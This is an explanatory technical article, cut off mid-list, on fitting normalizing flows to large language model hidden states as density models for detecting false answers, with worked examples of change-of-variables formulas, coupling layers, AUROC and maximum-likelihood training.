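# Normalizing flows as density models for the hidden states of large language models

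## Hidden states, probability densities and out-of-distribution scores

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that learns the distribution of a collection of vectors and can then assign an exact probability density to any new vector. Flows can model many kinds of continuous data, such as images, sound or robot movements. They can also model the hidden states of a large language model, which are the vectors that represent text inside it. This could help detect false answers. If a flow has learned the distribution of hidden states that accompany ordinary, correct answers, then an answer whose hidden states get a low density is unusual and might be false, though the inference from unusual to false is contested.

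### From an answer to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all such models, represents each token as a list of d numbers and revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state is the list for one token after one layer. Each model has a fixed d, which is 2048 in Qwen2.5 3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and 5120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. The smaller model has 36 layers, so the hidden states for a 100-token answer contain about 7.4 million numbers.

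A density model needs an input of fixed length, but answers vary in length. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) lists this among the practical obstacles to using hidden states, along with their size and the variation in d and the number of layers between models. For example, a flow built for vectors of 2048 numbers cannot accept a vector of 5120.

The simplest solution is to keep the hidden state of one token. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), a method for detecting false answers, puts the question in front of the answer and takes the hidden state of the last token, which can carry information from everything before it. Another option is to average the hidden states over all tokens of the response. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared the two approaches on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written by six models from source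 passages and checked by people for unsupported content. A separate model processed each finished answer, and a linear classifier used that model's hidden states to judge whether the passage supported the answer. Averaging scored higher at all 28 combinations of layer and model. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaging with Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.733, compared with 0.632 for the second-last token and 0.524 for the last token of the prompt. The average excluded the question and the passage because supported and unsupported answers to the same prompt share those tokens.

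That result comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds, and it may not carry over to a density model. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single aberrant hidden state, which moves the mean of a 100-token answer by only a hundredth of its own deviation.

The alternative is to score every token separately. Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, computed a density at each step of generation, so that a sudden drop could trigger an immediate correction. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, instead scored each token using the geometry of the model's output layer, then averaged the scores over the answer. When two hidden states deviate in opposite directions, the deviations cancel if the vectors are averaged, but both tokens still raise the average score.

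### Density and log-likelihood

A probability density is probability per unit of volume at a point, and it can exceed one. For example, a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval, because a total probability of one is spread over a length of 0.1. The probability of landing in a small region around a point is approximately the density there multiplied by the region's volume.

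In thousands of dimensions, probability densities become extremely large or small, so practitioners use their logarithms. The log-likelihood of a vector is the logarithm of the density that a fitted model assigns to it. A flow computes the log-likelihood by mapping the vector to a simple distribution and correcting for how much the map stretches or shrinks space at that point (*NF-VLA*, 2026).

A log-likelihood is informative only when compared with those of other vectors under the same fitted model, because its value depends on the dimension and scale of the hidden states. A standard Gaussian, which has mean zero and variance one in every coordinate, has a peak log-likelihood of about −1,882 in 2048 dimensions and about −4,705 in 5120. Doubling every hidden state and refitting the model to match would lower every log-likelihood in 2048 dimensions by about 1,420 without changing how the vectors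 rank.

### Why density is not token probability

The token probabilities that a language model outputs are different from the density of a hidden state. Du and colleagues give the standard formula for the next-token probabilities as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state after the last layer. The matrix W and the vector b produce one number per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities describe the next token given h, whereas the density measures how thickly the reference data fill the space around h.

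A hidden state's density can be high when the next token's probability is low, and vice versa. After the words "My name is", the hidden state may be ordinary even though the probability is spread over thousands of names. A high token probability doesn't guarantee that the hidden state is familiar or that the answer is true.

An untruthful generation, often called a hallucination, is output that is false or unsupported by its source. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) separates factuality errors, which contradict or invent facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the prompt, the supplied context or sound logic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that such errors persist because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If all errors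 were low-confidence guesses, token probability would expose many of them.

Models give some wrong answers with high certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently, then asked them again after a preamble in the voice of a child with a school project. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, an instruction-tuned Llama model now answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98, although it had previously given the right answer, hydrogen chloride. An instruction-tuned Mistral model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99, and about a fifth of that model's errors under this preamble had a probability of 0.9 or more. In *HACK*, a follow-up study of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025)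 found that 9 to 43 percent of errors of this type, where the model can produce the right answer, were made with high certainty.

Falsehoods like these are the best reason to look for a signal other than token probability, but they do not show that density is that signal. The hidden state behind "hydrogen gas" may lie in a low-density region or among the hidden states of thousands of correct chemistry answers.

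### Out-of-distribution scores, thresholds and AUROC

A density model needs a reference set, the hidden states its builders count as normal. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the reference set. An OOD score is a number computed for each input, and it should be higher for OOD inputs. For a flow, the obvious choice is the negative log-likelihood.

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual definitions. The detector flags an input whose score exceeds the threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Suppose three normal answers score 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD answers score 4, 6 and 9.

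| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 3.5 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 5.5 | 2/3 | 0/3 |

No threshold separates the two groups, because the OOD answer at 4 lies below the normal answer at 5. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random normal one, with ties counting half. The OOD answer at 4 scores above two of the three normal answers, and those at 6 and 9 score above all three, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the lowest OOD answer had scored 5 instead of 4, it would have tied with the highest normal answer, and the AUROC would have been 8.5/9, or 0.94.

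AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be unreliable at flagging false answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are false, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent flags 90 false answers and 90 true ones, so half its alarms are wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues ran into a similar problem. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, of which about a tenth contained unsupported content, their classifier had AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824. At its default threshold, its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only about 0.40.

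Many papers also report a figure called FPR95, but its definition varies. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), it is the share of safe prompts that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of harmful ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the same label for the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold lets 95 percent of normal inputs pass, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

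### Learning from normal examples alone

The main attraction of a density model is that one can fit it without examples of failure. A classifier learns to separate two labelled groups, so it may miss kinds of failure that are missing from its training data. Ganguly and colleagues make this argument about harmful prompts: defenders must keep extending their catalogue of known attacks, because an attacker needs only one pattern outside it. They fitted their detector to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The detector is not a flow, and it works on vectors from separate text-embedding models rather than on the hidden states of the model it protects, but the same argument applies to flows fitted to hidden states.

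One can set the threshold using normal data alone. If 5 percent of held-out normal examples score above it, the false-positive rate on similar data will be about 5 percent. Measuring the true-positive rate requires examples of failures.

Fitting a density model to truthful answers still requires someone to check that the answers are true. Du and colleagues avoided the checking by starting from unlabelled answers, which mix true and false ones in unknown proportion. A density model fitted to such a mixture would assign high density to frequent errors. The language model's own training data is also hard to use as a reference. Liu and colleagues point out that it is often proprietary and in any case too large to process, and that a small sample can bias the estimates. In their test on commonsense questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a score that used the average hidden state from the benchmark's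 own training questions reached an AUROC of 0.628. The same score reached 0.661 with an average derived from the model's output weights, which required no data.

### Four premises

The case for using a flow's log-likelihood to catch untruthful generations depends on four premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The flow estimates the density well. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and labelled collections of answers tend to number in the thousands too. Even a linear classifier can overfit under those conditions: with all 5120 numbers from Qwen2.5 14B, the one that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers ranked its training data almost perfectly, at 0.9995, and new answers at 0.801. Compressing the vectors to 512 numbers raised the second figure to 0.894. Nielsen and colleagues compressed theirs to 128 before modelling the density. Compression makes estimation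 easier, but no density model can register a difference that the compression has removed.

2. Low density marks what differs from the reference set. This sounds like a definition, but it is an empirical claim, and *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) announces in its title that it can be wrong. Part of the trouble is geometric: in high dimensions the typical set, the region that holds nearly all samples, can exclude the point of highest density.

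3. Untruthful generations leave the region that truthful ones occupy. Nielsen and colleagues adopt this as a working assumption, placing factual generations in regions of high density and hallucinations outside them. Their training procedure then helps to make it so, because it uses labelled hallucinations and pushes their compressed hidden states towards low density. Good detection after such training does not show that false answers would have landed there unaided. *EigenTrack* (2025) starts from a related hypothesis, that the structure of hidden states weakens towards noise during both hallucinated and OOD generation. A warning comes from *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), which found that leading detectors based on internal states performed close to random on new kinds of data, and that a spurious correlation drove much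 of their success on RAGTruth. Such detectors may have learned the marks of a dataset and not of falsehood.

4. The flow shows the difference better than simpler methods do. Token probability costs nothing extra. In the experiments of Nielsen and colleagues on four models of one to eight billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, but only 0.47 to 0.53 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. A single Gaussian fitted to the reference set gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread, and like a flow it needs no failures to learn from. Where labelled failures do exist, the rival is a linear probe, a linear classifier on hidden states. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, although the length of the answer alone scored 0.664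 there. A flow that merely matched a probe would still be useful in settings where nobody has labelled the failures, but to justify its extra machinery there it would have to beat the single Gaussian.

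## How a normalizing flow computes an exact density

A flow f maps a hidden state h to a vector z = f(h). Training adjusts f until the z vectors of the reference set look like samples from the base distribution, which is usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables rule from calculus corrects the density for how f stretches and shrinks space.

### The change-of-variables formula

In one dimension, suppose that f is smooth and always increasing, and take an interval of tiny width w around h. The function maps it to an interval around f(h) whose width is about f′(h) · w, where f′(h) is the slope. A random value lies in the original interval exactly when its image lies in the new one, so the two intervals hold the same probability. Density times width gives p(h) · w for the original and p_base(f(h)) · f′(h) · w for the image. Equating them and cancelling w leaves

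p(h) = p_base(f(h)) · |f′(h)|

The absolute value is needed for decreasing functions, which have a negative slope but still map an interval to one with positive width. In the earlier example, h is uniform between 0 and 0.1, and f(h) = 10h maps it to a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1. The base density is 1 and the slope is 10, so the density of h is 1 × 10 = 10, as before.

In d dimensions, a small box replaces the interval and the Jacobian replaces the slope. The Jacobian, written df/dh, is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of zᵢ with respect to hⱼ. The map turns the box into a slanted box, and the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant is the ratio of the new volume to the old. The same argument about equal probabilities then gives, after taking logarithms,

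log p(h) = log p_base(f(h)) + log |det df/dh|

For a standard Gaussian base, log p_base(z) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖z‖², where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates of z. This term is highest at the origin. The other term, the log-determinant, is positive where the map stretches volume and negative where it shrinks it. In their paper on NICE, an early flow built from deep networks, Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) explain that the log-determinant is essential because, without it, a map could raise the likelihood of all the data just by squeezing them towards the peak of the base distribution.

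The formula holds only if f is invertible and both f and its inverse are differentiable. This means z must have as many dimensions as h (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*). A flow on the 2048-dimensional hidden states of Qwen2.5 3B, for example, must output 2048 numbers. Modeling fewer dimensions requires compressing the hidden states first, and the flow then gives the density of the compressed vectors.

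Flows gain their flexibility by applying simple invertible maps one after another. The composition f is also invertible, and its log-determinant is the sum of the maps' log-determinants, each evaluated at the vector that enters that map. Many authors write f in the opposite direction, from the base distribution to the data, which flips the sign of the log-determinant.

### The cost of a determinant

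Computing the determinant of an arbitrary d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, goes through the d diagonal positions one at a time and updates up to d² other entries at each. With d = 2048, d³ is about 8.6 billion, and with d = 5120 it is about 134 billion. A flow with an unrestricted Jacobian would require this computation for every vector at every layer, plus d passes of automatic differentiation to compute the matrix itself.

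Flow designers avoid the cost by choosing maps with a triangular Jacobian. Suppose that z₁ depends only on h₁, z₂ only on h₁ and h₂, and so on. Every entry above the diagonal is then zero, and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, so

log |det df/dh| = Σᵢ log |∂zᵢ/∂hᵢ|

For d = 2048, this is a sum of 2048 logarithms. The entries below the diagonal do not affect the result. In two dimensions, this is because such an entry slides one side of a small square along its own length, turning the square into a parallelogram of the same area.

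Papamakarios and colleagues prove that triangular maps are enough to represent any density that is positive everywhere and has smooth conditional probabilities. Let zᵢ be the probability that coordinate i is at most hᵢ, given the values of the earlier coordinates. The Jacobian of this map is triangular, its diagonal entries are the conditional densities, and their product is p(h), so z is uniform on the unit cube. A similar map turns the uniform distribution into a Gaussian. The proof shows that a suitable triangular map exists, but not that a network of practical size can represent it or that training will find it.

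### Whitening, or the Gaussian as a flow

The simplest useful flow shifts and linearly transforms the data so that they have mean zero, variance one in every coordinate and no correlations. Statisticians call this whitening. Let μ be the mean of the reference set and C its covariance matrix. One can always factor an invertible covariance matrix as C = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with positive diagonal entries and Lᵀ is its transpose. The flow and its inverse are

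z = L⁻¹(h − μ) and h = Lz + μ

The Jacobian is L⁻¹ everywhere, so the log-determinant is −Σᵢ log Lᵢᵢ, which equals −½ log det C. Substituting into the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(h) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ log det C − ½ (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the log-density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C. Here (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which equals ‖z‖². Fitting a flow with one affine layer is therefore the same as fitting a single Gaussian. The flow's negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank hidden states identically and have the same AUROC. Once L is known, scoring a vector takes on the order of d² operations.

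Whitening accounts for how coordinates vary together, which ordinary distance ignores. Suppose the mean is zero, the two coordinates have variances 4 and 2, and their covariance is 2. Then L has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The vector (2, 2) becomes z = (1, 1), with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2. The vector (2, −1) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it becomes z = (1, −2), with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5. It is more atypical because its coordinates have opposite signs, whereas the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

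Papamakarios and colleagues call whitening the clearest predecessor of modern flows and say Chen and Gopinath (2000) were perhaps the first to use it for density estimation. Stacking whitening layers adds no flexibility, because composing two affine maps gives another affine map. A flow therefore needs nonlinear layers to improve on the Mahalanobis distance.

### Additive coupling

Additive coupling, the layer introduced in *NICE*, bends the data in a way that is trivial to undo. It splits h into two parts, a and b. It copies a, and it shifts b by an amount that depends on a:

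z_a = h_a and z_b = h_b + m(h_a)

The function m can be any neural network. The inverse is h_a = z_a and h_b = z_b − m(z_a), which doesn't require inverting m. The Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so the log-determinant is zero. Each direction takes one pass through m.

Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, use a two-dimensional density that shows why bending the space helps. The coordinate h₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and given h₂, h₁ is Gaussian with mean h₂²/4 and variance 1. Samples form a crescent, and a single Gaussian can cover it only with an ellipse that includes much of the empty space inside the curve. An additive coupling layer that copies h₂ and subtracts h₂²/4 from h₁ straightens the crescent. Halving h₂ then gives a standard Gaussian, so the flow's density is correct everywhere.

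Each coupling layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged, so the next layer has to swap the roles of the two halves. Dinh and colleagues found that at least three layers are needed for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four. Additive coupling preserves volume, so they multiplied each final output by a learned factor Sᵢᵢ, which gives the whole flow a log-determinant of Σᵢ log |Sᵢᵢ|. Their image datasets had between 784 and 3072 dimensions. The hidden states of Qwen2.5 3B have a dimension within that range, but they lack the spatial regularity of images.

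In a uniformly scaling flow, the log-determinant is the same for every input. The negative log-likelihood is therefore ½‖f(h)‖² plus a constant, where ‖f(h)‖ is the distance from the origin after the nonlinear map f. This extends the Mahalanobis distance to curved data. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, proved that training these flows by maximum likelihood amounts to a version of Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map normal data close to a chosen centre. Deep SVDD has a degenerate solution in which the network maps every input to the centre. The flow's log-determinant rules this out because it goes to minus infinity as the map shrinks volumes to zero.

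### Affine coupling, with a worked example

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, let the layer scale part b as well as shift it:

z_a = h_a and z_b = h_b ⊙ exp(s(h_a)) + t(h_a)

Here s and t are neural networks with one output for each coordinate of b, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The exponential keeps every scale factor positive, so the inverse always exists:

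h_a = z_a and h_b = (z_b − t(z_a)) ⊙ exp(−s(z_a))

The diagonal of the Jacobian contains ones for part a and the scale factors for part b, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Scoring and inverting each take one pass through s and t. NVP stands for "non-volume preserving", because the amount of stretching now varies with the input.

Suppose the layer acts on a vector of two numbers, with s(h₁) = 0.5h₁ and t(h₁) = −3h₁, and we want the density the flow assigns to h = (1, 2) under a standard Gaussian base.

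1. The layer copies h₁, so z₁ = 1.
2. The scale output is s = 0.5, which means a factor of exp(0.5) = 1.6487, and the shift is t = −3. This gives z₂ = 2 × 1.6487 − 3 = 0.2974.
3. The base term is −log 2π − ½(1² + 0.2974²) = −1.8379 − 0.5442 = −2.3821.
4. The log-determinant is s = 0.5.
5. The log-density is −2.3821 + 0.5 = −1.8821, so the density is exp(−1.8821) = 0.152.

The full Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (−1.3513, 1.6487). Its determinant is 1.6487 regardless of the lower-left entry. Running the inverse confirms the map: (0.2974 + 3) × exp(−0.5) = 2.

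A different input shows how this flow departs from a distance score.

| | h = (1, 2) | h = (−1, −4.456) |
|---|---|---|
| Image z | (1, 0.297) | (−1, 0.297) |
| Log of base density | −2.382 | −2.382 |
| Log-determinant | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-density | −1.882 | −2.882 |
| Density | 0.152 | 0.056 |

The flow maps both vectors to points equally far from the origin, but it gives (1, 2) a density 2.7 times higher because it stretches space around that vector and compresses it around the other. Abu Zaid and colleagues warn that a log-determinant that varies with the input can confound anomaly scores.

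Image flows can split the coordinates in spatial patterns, such as a checkerboard of pixels. A hidden state has no such layout, so any split is arbitrary, and how the flow mixes coordinates between layers matters more. The simplest method is to shuffle them, which has a log-determinant of zero. A more flexible method is to multiply them by a learned matrix LU, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and U is upper triangular. The log-determinant is Σᵢ log |Uᵢᵢ|, so computing it also avoids the d³ operations needed for a general matrix.

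### Masked autoregressive flows

A coupling layer uses half the coordinates to transform the other half. A masked autoregressive flow transforms every coordinate using all the coordinates before it. Each layer computes

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ)

where μᵢ and αᵢ are functions of h₁ to hᵢ₋₁. The log-determinant is −Σᵢ αᵢ. If each μᵢ is a linear function and each αᵢ is constant, the layer is the whitening flow. With neural networks in their place, each coordinate still has a Gaussian distribution given the earlier ones, but its mean and spread can depend on them in any way.

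The flow computes all these values with one network, because running 2048 separate networks would be slow. It multiplies the network's weights by masks of zeros and ones, which remove every connection from coordinate i or later to the outputs μᵢ and αᵢ. A single pass then produces all the means and scales. The inverse, hᵢ = zᵢ · exp(αᵢ) + μᵢ, takes d passes to generate one vector, because μᵢ and αᵢ depend on the earlier coordinates of h. This doesn't slow down a detector, which only scores vectors that already exist. A related design, inverse autoregressive flow, computes μᵢ and αᵢ from the earlier coordinates of z instead. It is a poor choice for detection because it generates vectors in one pass but needs d passes to score one that comes from elsewhere.

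The order of the coordinates affects what a single layer can represent. In the crescent example, a layer can represent the density perfectly if it handles h₂ first, but not if it handles h₁ first, because a large h₁ is compatible with two values of h₂, one positive and one negative, and a Gaussian has only one peak. Papamakarios and colleagues showed that a stack of five layers learned both peaks even with h₁ first. They also described a conditional version, in which every layer receives an additional input y and the flow computes the density of h given y. For hidden states, y could be a summary of the prompt, so the score would measure how unusual an answer is for its question.

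### Spline layers

Affine layers treat each coordinate with a straight line whose slope and height depend on other coordinates. A spline layer replaces the line with an increasing curve made of K pieces. The simplest version uses straight pieces. If hᵢ lies between the points xₖ and xₖ₊₁, which the curve maps to yₖ and yₖ₊₁, then

zᵢ = yₖ + r(hᵢ − xₖ), where r = (yₖ₊₁ − yₖ) / (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

A neural network computes the points from other coordinates, following either the coupling or the autoregressive scheme. Each coordinate that the layer transforms contributes log r to the log-determinant. For example, a piece that maps the interval from 1 to 2 onto the interval from 0 to 3 has slope r = 3, so it sends 1.5 to 1.5 and contributes log 3, or about 1.10. To invert the curve, the flow finds the piece that contains zᵢ and solves for hᵢ. Binary search finds the piece in about log₂ K steps, so the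 curve takes no longer to invert than to evaluate. Scoring and inverting each take one network pass in a coupling layer, but an autoregressive spline layer is still slow to invert.

Straight pieces make the density jump at the points where they meet. Rational-quadratic splines, whose pieces are ratios of two quadratic functions, join with matching slopes and still have an exact inverse. With enough pieces, a spline can make a coordinate whose density has several peaks Gaussian in a single layer. Beyond the outermost points, the transformation is usually a simple function such as zᵢ = hᵢ, so an extreme value gets its density from a Gaussian tail rather than from the learned spline.

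### Transformer-based autoregressive flows

TarFlow, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2024, and its successor STARFlow use transformers to compute the shifts and scales. They work on a sequence of blocks of numbers instead of single coordinates. For block t, a transformer that can see only the earlier blocks outputs a vector of means μₜ and a vector of log-scales αₜ, and the layer computes

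zₜ = (hₜ − μₜ) ⊙ exp(−αₜ)

The log-determinant is minus the sum of all the log-scales. Successive layers usually process the sequence in opposite directions, so early blocks can also depend on late ones. Scoring takes one parallel pass per layer, and inverting a layer takes one step per block.

We can apply this design to a single hidden state by splitting it into blocks, for example 2048 numbers into 32 blocks of 64. We can also treat each token's hidden state as a block, so that the flow computes a joint density for all the hidden states in an answer. The log-likelihood would then fall when a hidden state is unusual given those before it, even if it would be ordinary after different ones.

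In *Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues assigned each token a Gaussian cloud in a continuous space and trained a flow, TarFlowLM, on sequences of points from these clouds. With affine layers, the flow had a perplexity of 148 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 17.5 for an ordinary transformer (lower is better). The team then replaced the affine layers' single Gaussian with a mixture of many. In one dimension, the new layer computes z = Φ⁻¹(F(h)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the mixture and Φ is that of a standard Gaussian. A version that modelled each token's whole vector with a mixture reduced the perplexity to 22.6. The token clouds clustered the data by design, so the gap may be a different size for hidden states. The result still suggests trying mixture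 or spline layers wherever hidden states form clusters.

In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a flow into the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. A separate encoder first compresses written reasoning into 64 vectors. Five small flow blocks based on the STARFlow design transform these vectors, and the language model then predicts a mean and variance for each one from the prompt and the vectors before it. The change-of-variables formula gives an exact likelihood for the reasoning vectors, which they used for training and for generating code. The encoder produces these vectors, so they are not the hidden states that an ordinary model computes as it answers, and the experiments did not use the likelihood to detect errors.

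### Continuous flows and the trace integral

A continuous flow has no separate layers. A neural network v gives a velocity for every position x and time t, and a point moves according to dx/dt = v(x, t). It starts in the base distribution at time 0 and arrives among the data at time 1. To score a hidden state h, a numerical solver starts at h and runs the motion backwards to find z. The log-density is

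log p(h) = log p_base(z) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂x) dt

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, evaluated along the path between z and h. The formula follows from the discrete one. During a very short time ε, the point moves from x to x + εv, a step whose Jacobian is the identity matrix plus ε times ∂v/∂x. Its diagonal entries are close to one and the others are close to zero, so its determinant is about 1 + ε · tr(∂v/∂x), and the logarithm of that is about ε · tr(∂v/∂x). Adding up the steps gives the integral. The minus sign appears because the motion runs from the base distribution to the data, and expansion along the way lowers the density.

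With this design, the network does not need a triangular structure. The velocity only has to vary smoothly enough for each starting point to have a single path. The flow takes the same amount of computation in either direction, but each score requires many evaluations of v, at least one for every solver step.

Computing the trace exactly is also slow, because obtaining all d diagonal entries takes on the order of d passes of automatic differentiation. Practitioners often use Hutchinson's estimate instead. They draw a random vector e whose coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and compute eᵀ(∂v/∂x)e, which takes a single pass. For example, if ∂v/∂x has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), its trace is 4. If each coordinate of e is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate is 6 when the signs agree and 2 when they differ, so it averages 4 but is off by 2 on every draw. In a detector,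 this noise can reorder hidden states whose true scores are close together, unless the user averages several estimates or computes the full trace.

### What "exact" means

A computed density is exact if it equals the fitted model's density up to rounding error, rather than being a bound or a sampled estimate. All the layered flows described above compute exact densities. Variational autoencoders, a common alternative, provide only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A continuous flow also defines an exact density, but its solver approximates the value, and Hutchinson's estimate adds noise.

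A flow's likelihood is exact for the vectors it models, but not necessarily for the data those vectors represent. TarFlowLM, for example, computes an exact likelihood for its continuous vectors but only a bound on the likelihood of the text, because each token corresponds to many possible vectors.

A flow computes its own density exactly, but that density can differ from the true density of the data. Suppose that hidden states were single numbers in two equally large groups, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. A whitening flow would fit a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10. Its exact density at 0 is 0.126, while the true density there is 0.004. Its density is also higher at 0, where there are almost no data, than at the centres of the groups, where it is 0.080, so it ranks these points in the wrong order.

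More flexible layers reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. In *Marginal Flow*, Negri, Jahn and colleagues (2025) argue that invertible maps struggle with data in several separate groups and cannot represent data confined to a lower-dimensional surface. In the first case, a smooth invertible map from a single Gaussian must leave at least a thin band of probability connecting the groups. In the second, the true distribution has no finite density in the full space, and a flow can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating more tightly around the surface. To check the fit, one can map data through the flow and see whether the results look like independent standard Gaussian numbers. In the example of the two groups, they would form two clumps instead.

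### Flows that only move hidden states

Some methods with "flow" in their names change hidden states without computing a density. Many of them draw on flow matching, which trains a continuous flow by regression on a velocity field instead of by maximum likelihood. A flow trained this way can still give a density if one end of the motion is a standard Gaussian and the method computes the trace integral along the path, although Negri and colleagues point out that the integral requires a computationally intensive solver.

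*TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao et al., 2025) uses flow matching to make answers more truthful. For each training question q, the team records the hidden state h_q of its last token at one layer. They then subtract the average hidden state over an incorrect answer from the average over a correct one to get a correction vector c. A network learns the velocity c − h_q at points along the straight line from h_q to c. For a new question, a solver follows the learned velocities from its hidden state to a predicted correction. The method projects this correction onto the main directions found in training, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden state of every token at that layer. The team uses a separate correction for each question because, in Llama-2-7b-chat, the direction from false to true answers varied considerably between questions.

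TruthFlow does not report a likelihood, and adding the trace integral would not give one. Its flow starts from the distribution of question states, whose density is unknown, so the integral would give only the difference between two unknown log-densities. The method also needs an incorrect answer for every training question, whereas a density model can learn from normal examples alone.

Flow-based steering is even further from density estimation. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a velocity network that takes a description of a concept and moves hidden states so that the model's text expresses it. In their main experiments on two Gemma-2 models, the network moved the states at layer 20 in three steps. They trained it to improve the language model's prediction of the desired text, with a penalty for moving states in similar directions for different concepts.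 Training used no base distribution or log-determinant. On the smaller model, the method scored 1.015 out of 2 for concepts absent from training, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. These scores measure control over the model's output, so they don't show whether a flow can recognise an unusual hidden state.

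## Fitting a flow to hidden states by maximum likelihood

To fit a flow, one adjusts the parameters φ of its networks until the hidden states in the reference set have a high average log-likelihood. For N hidden states h⁽¹⁾ to h⁽ᴺ⁾, the loss to minimise is the mean negative log-likelihood:

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p_φ(h⁽ⁿ⁾)

With a standard Gaussian base, the change-of-variables formula turns this into

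L(φ) = (d/2) log 2π + (1/N) Σₙ [½‖f(h⁽ⁿ⁾)‖² − log |det df/dh|]

where df/dh is the Jacobian at h⁽ⁿ⁾.

### What the loss measures

Minimising L brings the model close to the data distribution p in a specific sense. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to the model is the average of log p(h) − log p_φ(h) over hidden states drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Splitting the average gives

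E_p[−log p_φ(h)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_φ)

where H(p) = −E_p[log p(h)] is the entropy of the data. Changing φ does not affect H(p), so the parameters that minimise the left side also minimise the KL divergence. The loss L estimates the left side from a finite reference set, so the equivalence holds only in the large-sample limit, as *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (2026) points out. The same divergence also separates the distribution of the outputs z from the standard Gaussian, which is why inspecting z is a valid check on the fit.

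Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard Gaussian. A model with the correct variance of 1 has an expected loss of 1.419, which is the entropy. A model with variance 4 has an expected loss of 1.737, and the difference of 0.318 is its KL divergence. Nobody knows the entropy of real hidden states, so we couldn't tell from a loss of 1.737 whether the fit was good. We could only compare it with the loss of another model, such as a single Gaussian, on the same data.

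The loss also only weakly constrains the density in regions without data, and an OOD detector depends on the density there. If a model moves 1 percent of its probability from the data to an empty region, its loss rises by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01.

### The training loop

1. Choose a language model, a layer and the token positions to keep. Run the model over the reference texts with its weights frozen, and save the hidden states.
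2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by document or question. If tokens from one answer land in both the training and test sets, the test likelihood will look too good.
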